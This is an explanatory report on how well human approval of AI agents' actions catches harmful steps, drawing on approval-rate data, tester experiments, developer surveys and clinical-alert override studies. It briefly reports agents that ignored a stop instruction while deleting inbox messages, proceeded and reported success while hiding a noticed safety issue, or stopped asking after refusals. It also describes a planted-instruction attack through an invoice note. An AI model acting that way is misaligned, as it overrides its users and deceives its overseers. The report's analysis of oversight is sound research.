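# How much assurance human approval of AI agents' actions provides

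## What kinds of approval are there, and what does catching mean?

Human approval of AI agents means having a person accept or refuse what an AI system does on someone's behalf. It is one of the most common safeguards for these systems. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026 and found that 15 let users approve or reject individual operations while the agent was working. How much harm this prevents depends on when the person receives the request, how much of the agent's work it includes, and what happens if nobody answers.

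### Agents and actions

Researchers have not settled on a definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's description, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with one from Anthropic that emphasizes a language model directing its own use of tools. The tools matter most for approval, because a system without them can only produce text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats any AI system with tools for taking actions as an agent, and counts its activity in individual tool calls.

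Here an agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment account. An action is a step in which the agent reads or changes something outside itself. Sending an email and opening a customer's file are actions, but working out what the email should say is not.

Whoever builds or deploys the agent decides how closely a person supervises these actions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every step. They describe five roles for the user, starting with an operator who directs everything and ending with an approver and then an observer.

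Suppose a company uses an agent to manage its cloud systems, the rented servers, databases and storage that its products run on. The agent restarts services, deletes old files, changes who has access to what, and emails customers about outages. In a week it takes 1,000 consequential actions, meaning actions that could do damage if they were wrong. Ten of them are harmful, which here means the company would have refused them if it had understood their effects. Four of those ten are irreversible, such as deleting a database that has no backup or emailing one customer's records to another. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and every later calculation uses them.

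Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls from real use were irreversible, but this is only a loose comparison because that share includes good actions, such as an ordinary email to a customer.

### The four kinds

| Kind | When the person acts | How many actions the person sees | If the person says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking pre-approval | Before the effect | Every action that triggers a request, up to all 1,000 | The action does not happen |
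| Sampled review | Usually after the effect | A chosen fraction | The action stands |
| Post-hoc sign-off | After all the actions behind the work have run | The finished work, and single actions only if the person looks for them | The work stays unaccepted, but its effects remain |
| Notification-only approval | Shortly before the effect, or after it | Up to all 1,000, as messages | The action goes ahead or stands |

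Under blocking pre-approval, the action waits until a person approves it. The company's agent finds a service running slowly, works out that a restart would help, and sends the engineer on duty a permission prompt, a message asking her to allow or refuse that one action. If she is asleep, the service stays slow until morning. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes a real example, Azure SRE Agent, whose Review mode shows the proposed fix with Approve and Deny buttons.

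An agent need not ask for approval of every action. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a research prototype in which developers label each type of action in advance as always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file is labelled always irreversible, so the system asks the user first. Scrolling a page is labelled never irreversible, so the system doesn't ask. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so a second language model decides whether to ask the user. Which actions the user is asked to approve therefore depends on the labels and on that model's judgement.

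With sampled review, the agent acts without waiting for approval. Once a week the engineer examines 100 of the 1,000 actions in the log. If she picks them at random, they will include one of the ten harmful actions on average. The other 900 go unexamined unless a complaint or an outage leads someone to check one of them.

In post-hoc sign-off, she reviews the work after the agent has finished it. Suppose the agent reports that it has cut the storage bill by a fifth, as asked. She accepts the result or sends it back. The agent may have made sixty deletions to get there, which she can inspect if she chooses. Her silence protects less here than under pre-approval, because the files are already gone when she is asked to sign. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 52.3% said that they check the result once the agent has finished.

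A single approval can be of two kinds at once. For example, a coding agent's changes may go live only after a person merges them. The merge is a blocking pre-approval for the live product, but it is also a sign-off on the commands the agent ran while writing the changes, because those commands have already had their effect.

With notification-only approval, the agent tells the engineer about an action that goes ahead unless she objects, so her silence counts as consent. The agent might announce a restart and proceed after ten minutes, or restart the service and then report it, as Azure SRE Agent does in its Autonomous mode. She can receive all 1,000 messages without delaying anything, which is much of the attraction.

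Real deployments mix these kinds of approval. Even in Review mode, Azure SRE Agent shows approval buttons only for operations on cloud infrastructure. It sends emails and posts to the company's chat system based on its own reasoning and the customer's standing instructions, unless the customer adds further controls. An engineer could therefore truthfully say that her agent was in Review mode even though it had leaked a customer's data in an email she was never asked to approve. Microsoft also lists Autonomous as the default for incident plans and scheduled tasks, although a new agent defaults to Review.

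### Approval rate and catch rate

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the approval stops or gets undone before they do harm. If the engineer catches three of the ten harmful actions, her catch rate is 30%. Organisations seldom know this number, because calculating it requires knowing which actions were harmful. Their software can easily log the approval rate, which is the share of all requests that people approve, harmful or not.

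An approval rate doesn't show how many harmful actions a reviewer catches. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an approval rate of 97% for permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. If the engineer answers a prompt for every one of the 1,000 actions and makes no mistakes, she refuses the 10 harmful ones and approves the other 990. Her approval rate is 99%, higher than that of Claude Code's users. A colleague who refuses ten harmless actions and approves all ten harmful ones also has an approval rate of 99%, although he has caught none of the harmful actions.

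The reason is the base rate, the share of all reviewed actions that are harmful, which is 1% in this example. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of harmful actions that the reviewer refuses, and *f* for the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses by mistake. Then:

approval rate = *b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)

When *b* is 1%, replacing a useless reviewer (*c* = 0) with a perfect one (*c* = 1) lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point, which a small change in *f* can hide. At a 97% approval rate, the 30 refusals could include all ten harmful actions and 20 harmless ones, or 30 harmless actions and no harmful ones. Only an extreme approval rate constrains the catch rate. For example, a reviewer who approves 99.9% of these actions has refused just one, so they have caught at most one of the ten harmful ones.

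Anthropic reads the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. A separate experiment, in which paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown, is better evidence of reflexive clicking.

A lower approval rate is just as hard to interpret without the base rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds approved or refused each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. The assigned task required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 went beyond it, such as reading the user's private messages. Participants blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of the required ones, so they approved about 73% of all actions. A perfect reviewer would have approved 61%. In the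 company's case, an approval rate of 73% would mean 270 refusals a week, at least 260 of them mistaken.

Yan reports the two percentages side by side because a system can block more overreach by blocking more of everything. Similarly, the catch rate reaches 100% if the engineer refuses all 1,000 actions, but then the agent does no work. Overreach is also a looser category than harm. One of Yan's seven actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed.

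Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, watch for two to four weeks, and then switch the patterns they consistently approve to Autonomous. That is reasonable if the engineer read the requests before approving them. But the log looks much the same if she approved them without reading, and the company would then be removing a check because she wasn't paying attention. Salerno and colleagues also caution against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because their participants described approving familiar requests out of fatigue or under pressure to deliver.

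Studies of older warning systems usually report an override rate instead, which is the share of a system's warnings that people dismiss. It covers only the cases that the system flagged. If the company adds a checker that warns the engineer about 50 of the 1,000 actions, and 5 of those 50 are harmful, she should override the other 45 warnings, or 90%. A high override rate may mean that people are careless or that the warnings are needless, and someone has to examine the individual cases to find out which.

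### What the catch rate is made of

A person can fail to catch a harmful action because it never reached her, because she saw it and took it for harmless, or because she recognised it too late. The catch rate is the product of the three corresponding shares:

**catch rate = coverage × share noticed × share stopped or undone in time**

Coverage is the share of harmful actions that are shown to a person. The share noticed is the fraction of those that she recognises as harmful, and the last share is the fraction of the recognised actions that she stops. If eight of the company's ten harmful actions reach the engineer, she recognises four of the eight, and she stops three of the four, then the catch rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 30%. This result is exact because all three shares come from the same set of actions. Multiplying shares from different sources, such as coverage from a company's settings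 and noticing from an experiment, gives only an estimate, because the experiment's dangerous commands may be easier to spot than the company's.

The result can never exceed the smallest of the three factors, so coverage is worth checking first. It is also easy to overestimate. Anthropic found that 73% of tool calls seemed to have a human in the loop in some way, based on its own model's classification from limited context. But this is a share of all actions, and coverage concerns only the harmful ones. If three of the company's ten harmful actions are emails, and the prompts cover only infrastructure, coverage is at most 70% however careful the engineer is. In Anthropic's data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with only 67% on highly complex ones.

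Users also choose to let some actions run without their approval. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. The 97% approval rate excludes actions that ran without a prompt.

The last factor depends on how much time has passed as well as on whether the action is reversible. An engineer who finds a storage folder open to the public can close it in seconds, but if it was open for two days, strangers may already have copied the contents. Four of the company's ten harmful actions are irreversible, so approval given after an action takes effect can catch at most six, even with full coverage and perfect attention.

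Blocking pre-approval holds the action until someone answers. Its weak point is likely to be the share of harmful actions noticed, because one person faces hundreds of prompts. Sampled review is limited by coverage, since most harmful actions fall outside a small sample. Sign-off is likely to be weakest on the share undone in time, because every action behind the work has run before the person looks. Notification alone is also likely to be limited by the share noticed, because nobody has to open the message.

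### Other reasons to ask for approval

Organisations ask for approval for reasons besides catching harm, and an approval can serve those purposes well with a catch rate of zero.

One purpose of approval is to assign responsibility. Azure SRE Agent accepts approvals only from people who hold its administrator role, so the company knows who was entitled to approve an action. If an administrator approves all 1,000 actions without reading them, the company can hold someone responsible for the ten harmful ones, but the approvals don't prevent any of them.

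Another purpose of approval is to leave a record. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs of what their agents had done. A good log helps an investigator reconstruct a deletion and may help the company prevent the next one, but somebody can use it to catch a harmful action only by reading it in time to intervene.

People also use approval to steer the work to their own taste. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a laptop charger and changes the agent's plan so that it buys from the manufacturer's site instead of Amazon. The original plan was harmless. In Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, and this kind of correction probably explains part of the gap. Anthropic also found that users most often interrupted Claude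 Code to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but to count them towards a catch rate, someone would have to establish what the agent was about to do and whether it would have caused harm.

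## How often does a person stop a harmful action when the agent must wait?

Under blocking pre-approval, a person can stop any harmful action she recognises, because the action waits for her answer. But people seldom recognised one in the experiment that tested this most directly. Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command among its coding agent's ordinary requests, and 143 (13.6%) refused it. People did better in two smaller experiments with short sessions. All three experiments measured only responses to requests that people saw, and many users have set up their agents to show them few requests.

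### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment used only for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the subject was how they answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

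The 95% interval around 13.6% runs from about 12% to 16%. It accounts only for chance variation in which testers took part, so it would be just as narrow if the set-up had been unrealistic.

The refusal rate also fell as testers answered more prompts, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The engineer who answers 1,000 prompts a week, or 200 a day, would reach the fiftieth about two hours into each workday. But fatigue may explain only part of the fall, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the two percentages therefore come from different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts before it appeared may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared.

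The testers may have refused some dangerous commands without recognizing the danger. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all permission prompts, most of which are presumably harmless. If the testers refused ordinary commands at the same rate, their 5% refusal rate for dangerous commands late in a session was only about two percentage points higher. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how often the testers refused ordinary commands.

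Anthropic ran the same 1,053 commands through the classifier behind its auto mode, a language model that reviews each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) and did equally well at every session length. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed, so human review added very little to the classifier in this experiment.

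### Which way the 13.6% could be wrong

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no data of their own to lose and knew less than a regular developer would about which commands the project needed. Some may also have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. 13.6% is therefore too low an estimate for an engineer protecting her own company's database. But real work also creates pressure to approve actions, such as the delivery deadlines that participants described to Salerno and colleagues.

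Knowing about the evaluation could have raised or lowered the figure. People usually take more care when they think someone is checking, which would make the figure too high for a person working alone. But testers who believed the vendor was judging their code may have concentrated on it and treated the prompts as an interruption.

Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the 13.6% result could mean that every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing it, or that one tester in seven read every prompt and the rest read none. In the second case, a company could solve much of its problem by finding the right reviewer. Giving each tester several dangerous commands would have distinguished the two cases, but it would also have put the testers on their guard. Even one dangerous command per session may be more than most agents produce. If so, 13.6% is too high an estimate for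 ordinary use, because people tend to miss what they rarely see.

The commands were also clearly dangerous, which many real ones are not. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, describes an incident from the company's log in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The command would have looked normal to someone who didn't know whose job it was. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, while the later version missed 11% of the commands in the experiment. The set of real cases is small and the versions differ, so this is only weak evidence that real cases are harder to catch. If they are harder for people too, 13.6% is again too high an estimate of how often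 a person stops a harmful action.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Its article does not list the commands. A company in that position might pick commands that its classifier handles well, or leave a less convenient study unpublished. Either choice would widen the reported gap between the classifier and the testers. Even together, they seem unlikely to account for most of a gap of 75 percentage points, particularly when the commands were supposed to be easy to spot. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted on his weblog that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. He wanted more independent confirmation of a different claim in the same article, that auto mode had stopped every attempt to hijack the agent with planted instructions.

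Some of these objections suggest that the testers' rate is too low and others that it is too high, and nobody has measured how much any of them matters. An attentive engineer working on her own system early in the day could well stop harmful actions several times as often as the testers did. Anyone who relies on her to do so all week needs evidence from how she responds to her own approval prompts.

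### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how bad the harm was, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

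Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% for auto mode. Manual approval also had a higher rate at every other severity Anthropic tested.

This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one. Someone about to work on a live database may prefer to approve each step by hand. If so, manual sessions would contain more serious harm because the work was more dangerous. The opposite bias is also possible, because auto mode lets sessions run longer and longer sessions have more opportunities to go wrong.

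The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and serious harm occurred in 60 of them, making the two modes equally safe. If the safety systems flagged 950 manual sessions and 2,500 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4%, as reported. These counts are invented, but Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones, and without them nobody can rule out that the difference comes from how many sessions were flagged in each mode.

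The 6.3% figure counts only harm that got through, not the harmful actions that users refused, so it is not a miss rate. It does show that serious, unrequested harm happens in sessions under manual approval, though some of that harm may have come from actions the user had exempted from prompts.

### Two experiments with higher refusal rates

In the study by Yan, 113 participants were split into three groups, and all of them supervised the same simulated day. The 34 people in one group decided whether to approve each action, one at a time, and blocked 59.6% of the overreach.

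For a second group of 44 participants, a language model reviewed the 18 actions first. It allowed eight and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Most of the prompts these participants saw deserved a refusal, yet they blocked only 53.9% of the overreach. The difference between the two groups is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that cutting the number of prompts from 18 to ten made people more discerning.

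The remaining 35 participants wrote their own rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information), they chose whether the agent could act freely, had to ask, or could never act. This group blocked the least, stopping 97 of 245 overreach actions, or about 40%. After statistical adjustment, its rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that had to review every action, with a 95% interval of 8 to 32 points.

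The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", so most overreach came back to them as a prompt. They approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically. In 56 of the 199 cases, the participant had said before the task that an assistant should never do such a thing, but participants still approved 24 of these. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

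Some of this overreach was mild, which lowers the blocking rates. Nearly everyone allowed the agent's phone call to the airport, for example. Excluding that call, the people asked to review every action blocked about 68% of the overreach. Seven of the 34 let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, counted a request as unsafe if it broke an explicit instruction from the user, which left less room for personal judgment. They gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much the screen displayed. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests and stopped the other 45%.

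| Experiment | Share of requests that were harmful | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% (overreach) | 60% | 6% |

The two higher figures come from people who had about a dozen decisions to make and no other work. Harmful requests were common enough that a participant would soon learn to expect them. Yan also described every action in plain language, so nobody had to interpret shell commands, the typed instructions a coding agent uses for much of its work. An engineer who answers a few well-explained requests a week is in a similar position, but one who answers 200 a day while writing code is much closer to Anthropic's testers.

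### What the prompt leaves out

Even under these favourable conditions, people approved about half of the harmful requests. One reason is that a prompt often leaves out information the reviewer needs.

Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, which lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and expects a report, so the request looks right. She would have to know what the file contains to see what is wrong.

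When Hossain and colleagues added the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's earlier steps to the conventional prompt, unsafe approvals fell from 55% to 32.5%. They fell to 24.2% in a version that spelled out the action's consequence, although this further drop could be due to chance. So the conventional prompt lacked information that people could use, but people still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests when the relevant facts were on the screen.

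The facts missing in the invoice case are about the past, but with many commands they are in a file that the command runs. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. One report concerned a prompt to approve "python3 setup.py", a kind of command developers see all the time. "Python3" runs code written in the Python language, and "setup.py" is a conventional name for a script that installs software. The prompt shows the command but none of the script. Approving it allows whatever the script contains, which could be an ordinary installation or code that copies the user's passwords to a stranger. Even a reviewer who reads the prompt carefully can't tell which it is without opening the file and any other files it calls.

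Willison described a variant in which a malicious software package contains instructions for the agent to fetch some "model files" before running its tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. He doubted that any version of auto mode could protect against this.

Zhong and colleagues counted uninformative prompts as a cause in 31 of the 290 reports. Automatic approval, where the user had let the agent act without asking, was a cause in 80. Neither count is a failure rate, because people file reports only when something has gone wrong. Victims may also find it easier to remember that they had turned prompts off than to judge whether a prompt had been clear. Still, the counts suggest that better prompts would not have helped many of these users, because they had turned prompts off.

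Such damage is often permanent. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the files, 40% involved some irreversible loss. In those cases, only refusing the action beforehand would have helped.

### What developers say about their own approvals

Surveys give some idea of how much people read permission requests, but they can't measure how often people catch harmful actions, because nobody can report the ones they failed to notice. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about these requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

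If nearly half of Anthropic's testers had read every prompt carefully and recognised a clearly dangerous command, the refusal rate would have been close to 50%. The comparison is loose because the two groups are different people, but either people overstate how carefully they read, or reading carefully by their own standards isn't enough to catch a dangerous command.

In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. This would catch more harmful actions than skimming every request equally, but it doesn't help when a harmful request looks routine, as "python3 setup.py" does.

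Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't necessarily review the agents' actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The types included reading secrets, changing live systems and contacting outside services. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be chance.

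That matters because a company may take good code review as a sign that its agents are under control, when an agent can leak a password while writing flawless code. However, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of harmful action, including destructive commands and the reading of secrets.

Developers who knew of problems with agents tended to review actions less closely. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and click through more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure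 someone, also reported more unreviewed approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

All of these answers are self-reported, and "often" means different things to different people. Wu and colleagues recruited whoever was willing through social media and a paid survey site, so their percentages may not hold for developers in general. The 61% is more likely to be too low than too high, because embarrassment would lead people to underreport careless approvals.

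### Harmful actions that nobody is asked about

Blocking pre-approval covers only the actions that trigger a prompt, and users can change which ones do. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had exempted some shell commands by June 2026, and most of their rules seem to be broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and that another 43% allow any command that starts with the name of a program such as Python, which can run whatever code the agent gives it. Under a rule that exempts Python, an agent that must ask before using the ordinary delete command can delete the same files from a Python script without asking, which a user may not realize when allowing it to run Python scripts.

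Anthropic's wording is unclear about whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. About 48% of active users had in effect given up prompts for shell commands on the first reading, and about 24% on the second. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure overstates how much human review was lost, because it counts a user who clicked once long ago the same as one who always keeps prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts turned off, which is a better measure.

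OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a "sizable minority" of internal users of Codex, the company's coding agent, had pre-approved every command beginning with "python". One user had given the agent standing permission to launch another copy of itself with all approvals off. These users work at a leading AI company, so ignorance of the technology probably doesn't explain their choices. Trębacz and colleagues blame frustration with constant requests, many for mundane network calls and simple scripts.

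Even a user who changes no settings sees only a fraction of what the agent does. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit the project's files and run commands without asking, and it needs approval to go outside. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues present as typical of internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have reached a person under manual approval. The share of harmful actions that reach a person should be much higher than 7%, since the sandbox is meant to keep the more dangerous actions from running without approval. But an agent can do a lot of damage to the project itself. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, only 42% of the cases involved harm outside the project folder. If a company's harmful actions followed the same pattern, approval prompts for actions outside the folder would cover at most 42% of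 them. Public reports are a poor guide to any one company, and this figure covers only damage to files.

All of these prompts come from the software around the model, which stops the action whether or not the model considers it risky. In other products the model itself decides when to ask, and it can fail to. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that an agent that browses the web and makes purchases asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the actions where it should have. OpenAI considers that an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. The agent asked before 99.9% of high-stakes messages and every financial transaction in the tests. These figures are from July 2025, and models have changed a great deal since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its newer model as significantly less likely than its predecessor to make unauthorised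 transactions or lose data, but the card's safety overview gives no figures for the difference.

A model that can identify which purchases need confirming may still miss a harm that depends on context. In *SEAM* (2026), researchers gave agents requests to complete on websites where a recorded fact about a person made the final step harmful. When the researchers separately asked the same models whether to proceed or stop, the answer was to stop in 29% to 45% of the harmful tasks if the fact was on the website's own record, but in only 2% to 14% if it had appeared several screens earlier in an email. Some agents noted a potential safety issue in their reasoning but confirmed the step anyway and reported success without telling the user about the issue.

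An agent can also learn not to ask for approval. *The Memory Trap* (2026) examines agents that keep notes between tasks and overgeneralise from harmless exchanges. In its tests, a user tells the agent during a trivial task, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, that it needn't keep asking. The agent writes this down and later faces a high-stakes task where it should check with the user first.

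Instructing an agent to ask for approval doesn't guarantee that it will. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

### An estimate of the catch rate

The last of the three factors is the share of recognised harmful actions that the person stops in time. With blocking pre-approval, this should be close to 100%, because a refused action doesn't run. The main exception is an agent that reaches the same result by another route. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on working. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals.

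The other two factors give a rough estimate of the catch rate for coding agents, assuming the habits that Anthropic recorded in June 2026. If harmful actions are spread evenly over sessions, and a quarter of sessions run with prompts off, coverage is at most 75%. Broad allow-rules lower it further. In the worst case, they let through every harmful action for the 48% of users who have them, which reduces coverage to 0.75 × 0.52, or 39%. Multiplying these coverage figures by the testers' 13.6% gives a catch rate between about 5% and 10%. At that rate, the engineer would stop at most one of the ten harmful actions that the company's agent takes in a week.

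Replacing 13.6% with the 59.6% from Yan's participants in the same calculation gives a catch rate of 23% to 45%. That is a reasonable hope for someone who receives a few plainly worded requests a day. If that person has also left every prompt on, and the prompts cover everything the agent can do, the catch rate could approach 60%.

The calculation assumes that the people who still see prompts are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. They may read more carefully, because the testers had to answer prompts, while many of the least patient real users have already turned them off. That would put the true figure above 5% to 10%. But sessions with the prompts off are probably longer and contain more actions, so they may account for more than a quarter of the harm. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, which sets aside the broadest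 allow-rules and sends the affected commands to the classifier. The estimate therefore describes users who keep manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it conceded in an earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reads every request.

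## What do overridden clinical alerts show?

Doctors face a similar decision when they prescribe drugs on a computer. Software checks each order against the patient's record and may show a warning, and the doctor then changes the order or dismisses the warning. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings, and in many hospitals more than 90%. Most of the warnings are needless, so the dismissal rate overstates the share of dangerous prescriptions that doctors miss. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 382 warnings from a Korean emergency department. Doctors had dismissed 93% of them but heeded 13 of the 28 that were relevant to the patient.

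### How a prescribing alert works

Suppose a doctor orders a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, for a patient who takes warfarin to prevent blood clots. The combination makes bleeding much more likely, so an alert appears before the order goes through. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert, which lets the order through as written. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* explains that such alerts describe the interaction and its possible harm, and often recommend a different dose, extra monitoring or stopping one of the drugs.

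Overriding an alert has the same effect as approving an agent's request, because in both cases a person lets a possibly harmful action go ahead. Doctors also see many alerts, few of which matter, and they can stop the order before the patient gets the drug if they recognise a danger.

The doctor wrote the order and may be inclined to defend it, while the engineer is judging an agent's proposal. That should make doctors override more. Two other differences should make them override less. The alert states the danger, whereas a permission prompt often shows only a command and leaves the engineer to work out what could go wrong. Doctors also have years of training in the subject of the alert.

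Alerts are also more selective than most permission prompts. In Park and colleagues' hospital, the software raised an alert for 10.5% of medication orders. Alerts are most like the warnings from the checker in the earlier example, which warns the engineer about 50 of the agent's 1,000 actions. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences matters, so a catch rate from a hospital can't be applied directly to agents. The hospital studies are more useful for showing how to interpret an override rate and how people respond when the warnings change.

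### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors later checked patients' records to judge whether the overrides had been appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

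| What the alert warned about | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| An allergy to the drug | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| An interaction between two drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| The dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Poor kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| The patient's old age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

These ranges come from the individual studies that Poly and colleagues list, excluding figures that combine several types of alert. Some differ from the ranges in the abstract of their paper. An override rate alone reveals little about whether doctors were right to override. Doctors overrode at least 74% of kidney alerts in every study, but the share of those overrides that were right ranged from 12% to 88% across studies.

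Some of the variation comes from how reviewers defined "appropriate". One of the most common reasons doctors gave for an override was "will monitor", which reviewers could accept if monitoring was a reasonable plan for that patient. Poly and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed that the doctors had understood the danger or done the monitoring. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, but they applied the same criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that the criteria were strict enough.

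More recent studies don't show a fall in override rates. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026), a literature review, reports that override rates for interaction alerts are consistently above 90%.

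The highest override rate comes from a large hospital in Alabama. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports 101,492 allergy alerts there in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, such as anaphylaxis.

Many of these overrides were probably right. The prescribed drug was the recorded allergen in only 9.7% of cases; the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already been given the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% the patient had been given it after the allergy was recorded. But doctors told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect an alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option, to get past it.

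Both can be true, because a doctor who overrides every alert without reading it is still right whenever the alert is unnecessary. The share of appropriate overrides therefore reflects the quality of the alerts more than the doctor's attention.

### From an override rate to a catch rate

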